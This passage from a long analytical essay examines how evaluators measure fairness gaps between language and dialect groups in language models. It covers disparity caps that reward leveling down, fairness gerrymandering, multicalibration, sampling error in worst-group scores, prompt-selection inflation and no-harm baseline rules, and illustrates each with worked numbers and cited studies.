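Suppose that 80% of a model's English users write standard English, for which it scores 90, and 20% write a dialect, for which it scores 65. If the test has the same mix, the English score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 65 = 85. The Hindi score is 75. When users are grouped by language, the gap is ten points and Hindi speakers are the worst served. If English is also split by dialect, the gap is 25 points and the dialect writers are the worst served, even though English scores higher than Hindi overall.

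Now suppose the developer has to meet a five-point cap on the gap between languages. The table shows three ways to do this, followed by an improvement that would break the cap.

| Version | Standard English | Dialect | All English | Hindi | Gap by language | Gap with English split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 65 | 85 | 75 | 10 | 25 |
| Dialect cut | 90 | 40 | 80 | 75 | 5 | 50 |
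| Standard English cut | 83.75 | 65 | 80 | 75 | 5 | 18.75 |
| Both at 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| Dialect raised | 90 | 90 | 90 | 75 | 15 | 15 |

Cutting the dialect score from 65 to 40 lowers the English score by five points and halves the reported gap, while Hindi gains nothing. The whole loss falls on dialect speakers, who were already the worst served, although it looks like ordinary leveling down when groups are defined by language. Group maximin by language does not penalize the cut, because the worst-group score W stays at 75. If dialect speakers are counted as a separate group, W falls from 65 to 40 and the model drops in the ranking.

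To pass the cap this way, the developer has to lose five right answers for every 100 English questions, no matter whose they are. Dialect speakers are fewer and may bring in less money, so losing their right answers may cost the developer the least. This could happen unintentionally if a developer filtered the training data for good writing and the filter removed most of the dialect.

The version with both at 80 also looks like pure leveling down when groups are defined by language, but dialect speakers gain 15 points and standard English speakers lose ten, which is a trade in favor of the worst served. The choice of groups can thus determine whether a change counts as leveling down.

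Raising the dialect score to 90 harms nobody, but it widens the gap between language groups to 15 points, so the model would fail even a ten-point cap that the original model passed. A one-point gain for dialect speakers would be enough to fail that cap.

The gap also depends on the share of English test items that are in dialect. If none were, the original model would score 90 in English and have a gap of 15 points. If 60% were, it would score 75 in English and have no gap.

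### Measured dialect gaps

Real dialect gaps are usually smaller than 25 points, but they persist in strong models. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave eight models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each in standard American English and in African American English. All eight did worse in the latter. These are the scores of four of them when they reasoned step by step:

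| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |

A two-point cap would pass Qwen and Gemma and fail GPT-5.5, which dominates both.

Unfamiliar spelling probably doesn't explain the dialect gap. In Yang's comparison, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random changes to the characters or translation into another language lowered it by at most 1.2. Yang also made nine models read the questions one character at a time, to test whether the gap came from how models normally break words into pieces. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four. A developer who wants to raise the dialect score may therefore have to change the training, though Yang trained no models and can't say at what stage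 the gap arises.

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the splitting result. Native speakers and long-term residents rewrote 400 questions in six regional varieties, and the study compared ten models' scores on these versions with their scores in standard Vietnamese. The average loss across the six varieties was 2.8 points. With the varieties grouped as Northern, Central and Southern, the largest loss is 3.9 points, for Central. Splitting Central into its four parts raises the largest loss to 6.2 points, for the provinces around Hue. Scores in the Northern variety, which is close to the written standard, were 0.4 points higher than in standard Vietnamese.

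Tran and colleagues also found a small gap in a weak model. Vistral 7B, a model adapted for Vietnamese, scored between 47.9% and 51.5% in the six varieties, while Qwen2.5 3B scored between 56.4% and 66.3%. Under a five-point cap, Vistral would pass and Qwen would fail, even though Qwen did better in every variety. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) likewise found substantial differences between five Arabic dialects, which a single Arabic score would hide.

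Some ways of reporting dialect gaps exaggerate them. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite test questions according to the grammar of six varieties of English. Among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by as much as 21.6 points, for Gemma 2B in Singaporean English on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This count leaves out questions that the model got right only in the dialect. Over nearly the whole test, Gemma scored 34.1% in both varieties. It was probably guessing much of the time, and rewording a question changed the guess.

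Comparing groups on different questions can also mislead. The rules for converting questions to Chicano English changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 6.1 points lower on the converted questions than on the full set in standard English. The model kept 95.2% of its right answers when the dialect changed, so the dialect can account for at most 3.3 of the 6.1 points, and the rest must come from those questions being harder.

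The study has stronger evidence for other gaps. On yes-or-no questions from Google users, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 87.7% in standard English to 84.6% in Singaporean English. Pan and colleagues found that much of the drop came from a few rules, such as using "y'all" or leaving out "is". Each of the three rules they examined most closely accounted for at least 45% of the drop on the questions it affected. They suggest training models on questions rewritten with such rules, which might raise scores in several dialects at once.

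Rewritten questions are a substitute for what people actually type. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, notes that most dialect evaluations use synthetic or stylized text, and instead tested models on 100 excerpts of real conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, scored 0.91 out of 1 at identifying five grammatical features of the dialect. Naming a user's variety of English seems to be harder. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble distinguishing varieties such as Canadian, Nigerian and Philippine English.

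An evaluator who used a model to sort real users would therefore put some of them in the wrong group, which tends to hide gaps between groups. In the invented example, if 30% of the people placed in the dialect group actually wrote standard English, the group's score would be 72.5 instead of 65.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Defining groups by one attribute at a time can also hide a gap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In its example, a population is evenly divided by race and gender, and a classifier gives a positive result to every black man and every white woman and to nobody else. Half of each gender and half of each race get a positive result, but no black women do.

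The income-prediction test by Zhong and colleagues shows a milder version. Accuracy was 70% for the styles of white men and white women, 75% for that of Black men and 60% for that of Black women. If the groups are equally large, the gap is 2.5 points by race, 7.5 by gender and 15 by both together. The model would therefore meet a five-point cap by race but exceed it by gender and by both together. A model wrote the four styles, so these figures are better as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence of how real people fare. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfy a limit for each attribute separately while breaking it for combinations.

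Kearns and colleagues respond by imposing the limit on a very large collection of groups at once. For each group g in the collection, they require

α(g) × |rate in g − overall rate| ≤ γ,

where α(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the limit. The rate can be the share of positive results or of false alarms. With dozens of attributes there are too many combinations to check one by one, so an auditor trains a second classifier to predict the first one's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the predictions are good enough, they reveal a group that the first classifier treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that no efficient method can be sure of finding such a group in every case, under standard assumptions in computer science. In practice, simple regression worked well enough for them to train classifiers on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

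Defining more groups does not remove the reward for leveling down under a disparity cap. As Kearns and colleagues note, a classifier that gives everyone the same result satisfies the cap for every possible group.

The factor α(g) causes a different problem. Kearns and colleagues include it because small groups are hard to measure, but it also makes bad treatment of a small group count for less. Suppose we apply the formula to accuracy in the dialect example, with equal numbers of English and Hindi speakers. The overall score is 80. Standard English speakers are 40% of users and score 10 points above it, which counts as 4. Dialect speakers are 10% of users and score 15 points below it, which counts as only 1.5. The best-served group therefore has the largest violation, and the worst-served group has the smallest.

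Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness rules should protect. With a limit of one point, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection. They also object that developers have an incentive to collect less data about a group, because doing so can make them look fairer, even though more data would probably help the group. If a model is right 15% of the time for some group and 85% overall, the weighted difference is 0.7 points when the group supplies 1% of the data and 14 points when it supplies 20%.

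*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) extends the four-fifths rule to every combination of attributes by limiting the ratio between any two groups' rates, without weighting groups by size. A limit that holds for every combination also holds for women, or for Black people, as a whole, which is the splitting result expressed in ratios.

The drawback is a very large number of small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a European audit that considers three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. A test with 10,000 items would have fewer than four per group on average. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) observes that this loses the statistical power that was a reason for using groups.

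### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard for many overlapping groups that doesn't compare them with one another. It starts from calibration within each group. If a lender gives some members of a group a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should repay. A lender could meet this requirement by giving every member the group's average chance, but that would hurt the members most likely to repay.

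Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration for every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection. The collection can include every group that a computation of limited complexity could identify from the data, such as members with steady jobs and no debts. This restriction to identifiable groups excludes the set of people a classifier gets wrong, which nobody can pick out in advance. Without the restriction, as Kearns and colleagues observe, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to that set.

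Unlike a disparity cap, multicalibration gives developers little reason to level down. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make any predictions multicalibrated without making them less accurate overall. A hospital that replaced white patients' lung cancer risk estimates with a single average would also fail multicalibration if the groups included white smokers, whose risk is well above that average.

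But a model can be calibrated for everyone and still serve some people badly. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in standard English, 65% in the dialect and 75% in Hindi, and reports those figures as its confidence. It is calibrated for all three groups, but dialect speakers still get a wrong answer 35% of the time, although the stated confidence warns them. Many uses of language models, such as explaining a tax form, involve no stated probability. Training a model to be calibrated for a rich collection of groups also runs into the same worst-case difficulty as the audit by Kearns and colleagues.

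### Which groups have claims to equal service?

None of these methods can tell an evaluator which groups to include. Formally, any division of the test items will do, including division by topic. A model might score 95 in history and 70 in chemistry, but nobody belongs to chemistry. The same student may ask about both, and making the history answers worse would treat no one more equally. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that, on reasoning tests, 46.3% of the variation in scores came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Gaps of this kind are therefore common, and they say little about inequality between people. (A topic can sometimes stand in for a group, as questions about sickle-cell disease might.)

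Languages are closer to the kind of groups egalitarians have in mind, because someone who speaks only Amharic can't avoid a model's weak Amharic answers. The egalitarian case is weaker for bilingual people who can easily switch languages, and for broad categories such as resource tiers, which combine speakers who have little in common.

Dialect speakers may have the clearest complaint. A low Amharic score might reflect a shortage of text that no developer could quickly fix. But a model that answers a question correctly in standard English and incorrectly in a dialect evidently contains the relevant knowledge. Pan and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on questions that models had answered correctly in standard English. The model's better answers for standard English speakers are then good evidence that the developer could have served dialect speakers better, which is what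 Thomsen's test for harm requires.

Whether a gap between demographic groups is troubling depends largely on its cause. If two prompts differ only in a person's name and one gets a worse answer, the person named in that prompt has clearly been wronged. But if a model scores differently for men and women because they ask about different things, the gap may be no more troubling than one between history and chemistry questions.

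Combinations of attributes matter most where disadvantages compound. Foulds and colleagues draw on intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in the 1980s for the idea that racism and sexism together harm Black women more than the sum of the two. They add that differences between groups in measured risk or merit often result from past unfair treatment. This is a good reason to examine Black women's scores separately, but it doesn't apply to every combination that a large table would include, such as left-handed accountants.

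### Groups or individuals?

In Parfit's examples, each person has a level of well-being, but a group's average may not match the level of anyone in it. An English score of 85 could mean that every user gets right answers 85% of the time, or that 85% of users always get right answers and 15% never do. A prioritarian would think the second case much worse, but a prioritarian sum over group averages is the same in both.

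The average is a better guide when errors within a group are random, because someone who asks hundreds of questions will then get roughly the group's share of right answers. Differences between dialects don't even out, because the same people get the worse answers every time. This suggests splitting a group when some identifiable members can expect persistently worse service than the rest. Splitting a group at random also tends to widen the measured gap, but nobody in the new groups can expect worse service than anyone else.

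Researchers on algorithmic fairness often contrast group fairness with individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar in ways that matter to the task. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an employer who adjusts a hiring model to favor men less. A rejected man complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that the two kinds of fairness don't rest on conflicting principles. Which qualifications should count as similar depends on whether past unfairness affected them, and such unfairness also motivates the concern about groups. Individual fairness doesn't fully treat people as individuals, since any model generalizes across people who have the same recorded features. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as a special case of group fairness.

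For a language model, individual fairness would mean giving equally good answers to people who ask the same thing in different words. Tests with matched questions come close to measuring this. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models judge whether posts were positive or negative. Among posts whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back, the judgment changed with the dialect for 13% to 48%, depending on the model. But consistency, like a small gap, doesn't guarantee good performance, because a model that called every post positive would be perfectly consistent.

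Groups also have practical advantages. Disadvantage often correlates with group membership, and discrimination law compares groups. A developer can respond to a low score for Amharic by collecting Amharic text, but has no obvious remedy for a list of individuals with low scores. Kearns and colleagues add that evaluators can check group rates without making assumptions about the population. Individual fairness usually requires such assumptions, for instance about how similar two job applicants are.

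A company that runs a chatbot could measure performance closer to the level of individuals by estimating how often each regular user gets a good answer and looking at the tenth of users with the lowest rates. This could reveal badly served people whom no existing category describes. The company would still have to judge which answers are good and allow for some users asking harder questions. It would also miss anyone who had stopped using the chatbot because the answers were bad.

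## How sampling error distorts the lowest score and the gap

A group's score on 100 test items is an estimate of how well the model would do on all the questions that group might ask, and another 100 items would give a slightly different score. The errors in any one group's score average out to zero over repeated samples, but an evaluator who picks out the lowest score tends to pick one that is too low. Similarly, if a company looked at the tenth of its users with the lowest measured rates of good answers, some of them would be there because they were unlucky.

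### Ten equal groups

Suppose a model serves two groups equally well, and each measured score is independently 76 or 84 with equal probability. Each score averages 80. The lower of the two is 76 in three cases out of four, so it averages 78. The gap is eight points half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages four points even though the true gap is zero.

The general argument is short. The lowest measured score is never above any group's measured score, so its expected value can't be above any group's true score μ_g:

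E[W] ≤ min over g of μ_g.

The same reasoning in reverse applies to the highest score. The expected gap is therefore at least as large as the true gap.

Suppose ten groups each have a true accuracy of 80%. If each group is scored on n items, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the random error) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or four percentage points for 100 items. On average, the lowest of the ten scores is about 1.54 standard errors below 80%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 3.08 standard errors.

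| Items per group | Standard error | Expected minimum | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 73.8 | 12.3 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 76.9 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 78.1 | 3.9 |

With 100 items per group, this perfectly equal model fails a ten-point cap about 70% of the time. With 1,000 it almost never does.

Sampling error produces a larger gap when there are more groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected gap between equal groups never falls as the number of groups grows, because adding a score can't shrink the range. For 42 equal groups of 100 items each, the expected gap would be about 17 points. An earlier draft of the study overlooked this effect. It compared the spread of a model's decisions across six groups with the difference between two runs on identical input, and read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity, although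 chance alone gives a ratio of 2.25.

Models A and B tie under group maximin, but sampling error also affects this comparison, slightly favoring A, the better model. A's other scores are far above its 60 in Amharic, so its lowest measured score is nearly always the Amharic one and averages 60. B scores 66, 65 and 60, so any of its three languages can come out lowest, and with 100 items per language its lowest measured score averages about 58.6. If evaluators tested the two models on separate items, B would still rank above A about four times in ten.

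### Fixing a gap that does not exist

In a typical test of the equal model with 100 items per group, the highest score might be 86 in Hindi and the lowest 74 in Amharic. This 12-point gap exceeds the ten-point cap, so the developer makes the model six points worse in Hindi. On the same test items, Hindi now scores about 80, the next-highest language probably scores about 84, and the model passes. But the model's true score in Hindi has fallen from 80 to 74 while its true score in every other language is still 80, so the developer has created a real six-point gap.

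Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual measures of disparity, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst groups, are too high on average. They warn that a developer who retrains a model to remove an exaggerated gap will probably make it less useful to every group for no reason.

Their remedy is to calculate the variance of the group scores, which sampling error inflates by a known amount, and subtract the average squared standard error to correct for it. In the ten-group example, noise alone produces a variance of about 16. The average squared standard error is also about 16, so the corrected estimate is close to zero. Lum and colleagues applied a refined version to an income classifier trained on the Adult dataset. The uncorrected calculation indicated with high confidence that recall differed by race and by age, but after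 the correction they could not rule out that there was no difference.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, prefer to keep the gap but report it beside the gap that chance would produce. An evaluator estimates the chance gap by shuffling the right and wrong answers among the groups many times, keeping each group's size fixed, and measuring the gap each time. The paper also shows that the bootstrap, a common alternative that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, works badly here. In simulations of ten groups, its 95% intervals never included the true gap when that gap was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was ten points.

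Requiring a gap to be statistically significant creates the opposite problem, because real gaps between small groups then go undetected. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, counted a gap as real only if it exceeded five points and was statistically significant. The rates at which the system wrongly flagged harmless items differed by 7.97 points between two language groups, but chance would produce a gap that large more than half the time (p = 0.59). The groups had only 12 and 46 harmless items, and in a group of 12 a single error changes the rate by 8.3 points. The test could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 36 to 41 points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller real gap.

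Larger tests reduce both kinds of mistake. If the usual error rate is 10%, Sabadin and colleagues estimate that about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is ten points higher. Detecting a five-point difference takes about 800 per group.

### The best of 36 prompts

Developers usually test many models or prompts and keep the best. This adds a second selection to the selection of the lowest-scoring group. Marchenko and Somov (2026) measured the combined effect of the two selections in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*.

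The experiments tested prompt optimization, in which software rewrites a starting prompt, tests the new versions and keeps whichever does best. The main model was Gemma 3 12B, and each task required a yes-or-no answer. In CivilComments, the model judges whether an online comment is toxic, and the eight groups are defined by the identity the comment mentions. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the groups are ten genres. In the third benchmark, it judges toxicity in six languages. The prompts included 11 simple edits that changed only how strict the model was told to be when unsure.

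A group's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items. Marchenko and Somov resampled the test items 4,000 times to estimate how much the best prompt would appear to gain by luck. Each time, they subtracted every prompt's actual gain from its gain in the resample, leaving only random variation, and recorded the largest difference. The average of these differences is the chance baseline, the gain to expect from the best of N prompts when none is better than the original.

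| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain in worst-group score | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than expected from chance alone. Many prompts changed how readily the model called a comment toxic, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five significantly lowered it. Splitting the test into groups therefore did not obscure an overall improvement.

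Only the best gain on MultiNLI was clearly larger than chance would explain, and even there, most of the improvement did not show up in the worst-group score. Of the optimizers' 22 prompts, 17 were significantly better than the original on the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov sorted the same answers into ten random groups and compared worst-group scores, typically none of the gains was significant.

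The prompts were as good as before, but each group now contained only a tenth of the items, so its standard error was about 3.2 (√10) times as large. Splitting groups therefore makes the measured minimum noisier as well as lower. Measuring each of the ten groups as precisely as the whole takes ten times as many items in total.

### When another group becomes the worst

A real gain for the worst-served group can also disappear from the worst-group score. Call the original prompt S₀, the new one S, and the group that scored lowest under the original h. By definition, W(S₀) = s_h(S₀). Under the new prompt, the minimum can't be higher than the score of h, so W(S) ≤ s_h(S). Subtracting the first from the second gives

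W(S) − W(S₀) ≤ s_h(S) − s_h(S₀).

The worst-group score therefore never rises by more than the score of the initially worst group. The two gains are equal only if that group is still the worst, or tied for worst, under the new prompt.

One of the optimized prompts for the six-language test shows the difference:

| | English | German | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Amharic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
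| Original prompt | 92.1 | 77.7 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Optimized prompt | 93.9 | 74.5 | 96.0 | 79.1 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 74.5 |

Amharic gained 6.1 points, but the minimum rose only 2.4 because German became the worst-served language. Of these two gains, only Amharic's was statistically significant. An evaluator who looked only at the minimum could have discarded a prompt that helped the group that was originally worst served.

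The optimized prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 29% of harmless ones, while the best of the simple edits caught 76% and wrongly flagged 30%. Because the optimized prompt caught more toxic comments without wrongly flagging more harmless ones, it had not simply made the model stricter.

A defender of group maximin could reply that the rule is meant to raise the lowest score, whichever group has it, and that 2.4 points is the correct measure of that. This is reasonable, but that figure doesn't show whether Amharic speakers benefited. Another prompt raised the minimum by 3.4 points and Amharic by 5.5, so which prompt is better depends on the measure used.

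The measured changes are a trade because German lost 3.2 points, but that loss was no longer significant once Marchenko and Somov corrected for testing six languages. With samples this size, it can be hard to tell a trade from an improvement that harms no language.

Even the gains that passed these tests did not carry over to other models. Four optimized prompts, two on the language test and two on MultiNLI, significantly helped the initially worst group on Gemma, but none helped that group on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B. With the prompt that raised the Amharic score by 6.1 points on Gemma, the score fell by 3.4 and 2.0 points on the other two models, though neither decline was significant. Both MultiNLI prompts caused significant losses on GPT-4o mini, and one did so on Qwen as well.

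Sampling error could make a lucky gain shrink toward zero in a new test, but it does not explain significant losses well. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the search had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. Four prompts and two other models are a small sample, but a developer who replaces a model should at least retest the old prompt for every group.

### Raising one label at the expense of the other

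Marchenko and Somov averaged over the two labels within each group before taking the minimum. WILDS, the benchmark collection they took CivilComments from, instead treats each combination of group and label as a separate cell, so comments that mention Black people form two cells, toxic and non-toxic.

The minimum over such cells depends only on the lowest one. If that is the non-toxic cell, a developer can raise the minimum by making the model call fewer comments toxic, even if the model then misses more toxic comments. This works until another cell is just as low.

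One optimized prompt raised accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people from 53% to 75%, but lowered it on toxic ones from 82.4% to 60.8%. The lower of the two scores rose by almost eight points, while their average went from 67.7% to 67.9%. Fewer people would have harmless comments removed, but the model would miss many more abusive ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a minimum over cells doesn't measure.

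### Testing until a model passes

Retesting can let a model that failed because of noise pass, but it can also let a model that really is unequal pass by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% in one language and 70% in another, and each test has 100 items per language. The true gap is 15 points, but the measured gap is ten points or less about 22% of the time. With ten attempts on fresh items, the developer has a 92% chance of passing a ten-point cap at least once without improving the model.

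Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, found something similar with mortgage records from Boston. They randomly split the data into training and test sets ten times and trained a classifier on each split, aiming for equal approval rates for men and women. The gap in approval rates averaged 20.1 points but was only 6.7 on the best split, so a developer who reported only that split would pass a ten-point cap. The ten classifiers had different training data, so some of the variation may reflect real differences between them.

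*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) found that choosing the model with the smallest gap from among 100 on one set of data sometimes produced no significant reduction in the gap on new data. Comparing many models this way is still often sensible, since some really are more equal.

Leaderboards create the same incentive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a developer who privately tests 20 variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and publishes only the best. This raised the expected top rating by about 50 points. In practice, Meta privately tested 27 variants before one Llama 4 release, according to earlier research cited in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026).

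This inflates a score less when the variants are similar, because nearly identical models tend to get the same items right by luck. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants provide as many chances for a lucky result as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

A larger test reduces the inflation of a top score, but Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SOTA or Luck?* that halving it takes about four times as many items. A more efficient solution is to choose the model on one set of items and report its score on another. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeat this with different splits of the data and average the results. For a disparity cap, the regulator or customer would have to keep the items used for the reported score secret and limit how often each developer could take the test.

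### Smoother measures and seven checks

One way to make the worst-group score less noisy is to average more than one low-scoring group. Marchenko and Somov tried averaging the lowest quarter of groups, rounded down, which is two groups out of ten. With six groups, the average includes only one, so it is the same as the minimum.

They also tried a softmin, which counts every group but gives low scores more weight:

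softmin = −τ × log[(1/K) × Σ exp(−s_g / τ)],

where K is the number of groups and τ controls how strongly it favors the worst. In most versions they first moved each group's score toward the average, to reduce the influence of noise. They set τ to ten percentage points. At that setting, without the adjustment, the four invented models score 70.9 (C), 69.3 (A), 63.3 (B) and 56.6 (D). Unlike the minimum, the softmin falls whenever any group's score falls, so it penalizes pure leveling down.

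Marchenko and Somov tested these measures by splitting each test set in half. On CivilComments, 60% of the differences between prompts that the minimum detected in one half also appeared in the other, compared with 69% for the lowest quarter and 87% to 89% for the softmin. But these measures ranked the prompts almost exactly as the plain average did, and Marchenko and Somov conclude that smoothing does not solve the problem.

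With τ at ten points, the softmin gives a group three points behind another only about 1.35 times as much weight, so it resembles an average when scores are close. That may suit an evaluator who wants to give low scores moderate priority. Lowering τ brings the softmin closer to the minimum but also makes it noisier.

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks before anyone believes a gain in the worst-group score:

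1. Measure the change on the whole test, without groups.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups of the same number.
3. Report how many prompts were in the comparison, and put the best gain beside the chance baseline.
4. Resample the items to see how often the same group comes out worst.
5. Report the number of groups and the width of the resulting intervals, and see whether the finding holds with a different number.
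6. Report the gain of the initially worst group as well as the gain in the minimum.
7. Try the prompt on another model.

The first six need only answers the developer already has, and the seventh cost less than $2.50 per benchmark. None of the seven directly measures losses to each better-served group. The first would reveal a large loss to a large group, but a small group could lose a great deal with little effect on the overall score. To detect leveling down, a developer also has to report the change for every group, with an interval wide enough to account for the number of groups compared.

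## Rules that block leveling down, and what they cost

Comparing every group's score before and after a change can also serve as a rule. The no-harm condition requires that no group score fall below that of a named baseline model. If b_g is the baseline's score for group g, a new model passes only if

s_g ≥ b_g for every group g.

With model A as the baseline, B fails because it scores lower in English and Hindi, and D fails because it scores lower in every language. The condition thus forbids both pure leveling down and general degradation. But it also rejects C, which scores four points higher in Amharic, the worst-served language. A model can replace A only if it scores at least as high in every language, so a developer could not accept a one-point drop in English even for a 20-point gain in Amharic.

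Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, defend this strictness for medicine, where doctors have a duty to do no harm. They think parity suits hiring and sentencing better. They accept using a patient's gender or ethnicity in a model only if it benefits each group. Each group must do at least as well with its own classifier as with a single classifier that ignores groups or with any other group's classifier.

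In their example, two groups of almost equal size have opposite patterns, so whatever predicts a positive result in one predicts a negative result in the other. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Slightly larger group | Slightly smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for everyone | 67 | 33 |
| One classifier with equal accuracy | 50 | 50 |
| A separate classifier for each group | 67 | 67 |

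Requiring equal accuracy lowers the larger group's accuracy by 17 points. Using a separate classifier for each group helps the smaller group twice as much without lowering the larger group's accuracy.

A company that had both A and C could do something similar by sending English and Hindi questions to A and Amharic questions to C. The scores would be 90, 80 and 64, which pass the no-harm condition. The company could therefore avoid the trade between A and C by running two models. Sorting questions this way is easy for languages but harder for dialects, which software often misidentifies, and for race or age, which the company would have to ask about.

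Separate models also need enough data for each group. Ustun and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of examples required grows with the inverse square of the accuracy advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples that number. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) reports that on HAM10000, a set of skin images, separate classifiers for gender or age groups did not beat the ordinary one. The no-harm solution was to keep the ordinary classifier for everyone, so no group was harmed or helped. According to the paper, its no-harm selection may also fail if the people a model later serves differ significantly from those in the data.

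*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that needs no group labels. The method divides people into groups itself and trains a classifier that each group should prefer. The paper reports that it was fairer and more accurate than methods that had the labels. But a guarantee for the groups it finds may not protect the groups an evaluator cares about. If it put Hindi and Amharic speakers in the same group, that group's average could rise while results for Amharic speakers got worse.

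Sampling error makes the strict condition very hard to meet when there are many groups. Suppose a new model raises true accuracy from 78% to 80% in each of 42 languages, and evaluators test the old and new models on separate sets of 1,000 items per language. In any one language, the new model has about a 14% chance of scoring lower than the old one, and its chance of passing in all 42 is well under 1%.

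Testing both models on the same items helps. Ustun and colleagues use McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. Relying on a significance test can make the condition too lenient for small groups. If a new model loses ten right answers and gains four on 100 items, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 9% of the time. An evaluator who used the usual 5% threshold would not count this six-point loss as harm.

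### Choosing the baseline

The no-harm condition is only as strict as its baseline:

| Baseline | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| A | A |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | C |
| D | A, B, C, D |

A developer who wanted to replace A with B could name D as the baseline, or train an ordinary model carelessly and use that.

Tan and colleagues guard against this by training many ordinary models and choosing the one closest to a "utopia point", where each group has its best score from any of the models. For the four invented models, that point is 90, 80 and 64. A is 4.0 points away, C is 10.8, B is 28.6 and D is 40.4, so A becomes the baseline. This method never picks a dominated model, because the model that dominates it is always closer.

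The choice can still depend on a model that nobody would use. Suppose we add a specialist model that scores 80 in Amharic and very low in the other languages. The utopia point moves to 90, 80 and 80, which is 20.0 points from A and 19.3 from C. C is closer, so it becomes the baseline, and A fails the no-harm condition.

In their benchmark, NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues treat the condition as a first preference, which allows trades that a strict veto would block. They search their zones in order, from "optimal" (both groups gain) to "sub-optimal" (a trade) to "degradation", and never choose from the fourth. For English and Amharic alone, with A as the baseline, C is sub-optimal and would be chosen if no model improved both languages. The zones are awkward to extend to many groups, because three languages already give eight combinations of gains and losses.

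Inside the best zone, Tan and colleagues choose the model with the smallest gap, which can also reward leveling down. Suppose the baseline scores 80 in English and 60 in Amharic. One candidate scores 90 and 65, and another scores 82 and 62. Both improve on the baseline, but the second wins because its gap is 20 points rather than 25, even though the first scores higher in both languages. A developer who had the first could gain by leveling it down to the second. Choosing the passing model with the highest mean would remove this incentive.

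If every release serves as the baseline for the next, a strict no-harm condition also rules out leveling down in stages, since no score can fall. But if the condition allows a one-point drop per release to account for sampling error, a language could lose ten points over ten releases. The evaluator can prevent this by also comparing each release with the original model.

### A minimum for every group

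A floor F requires

s_g ≥ F for every group g.

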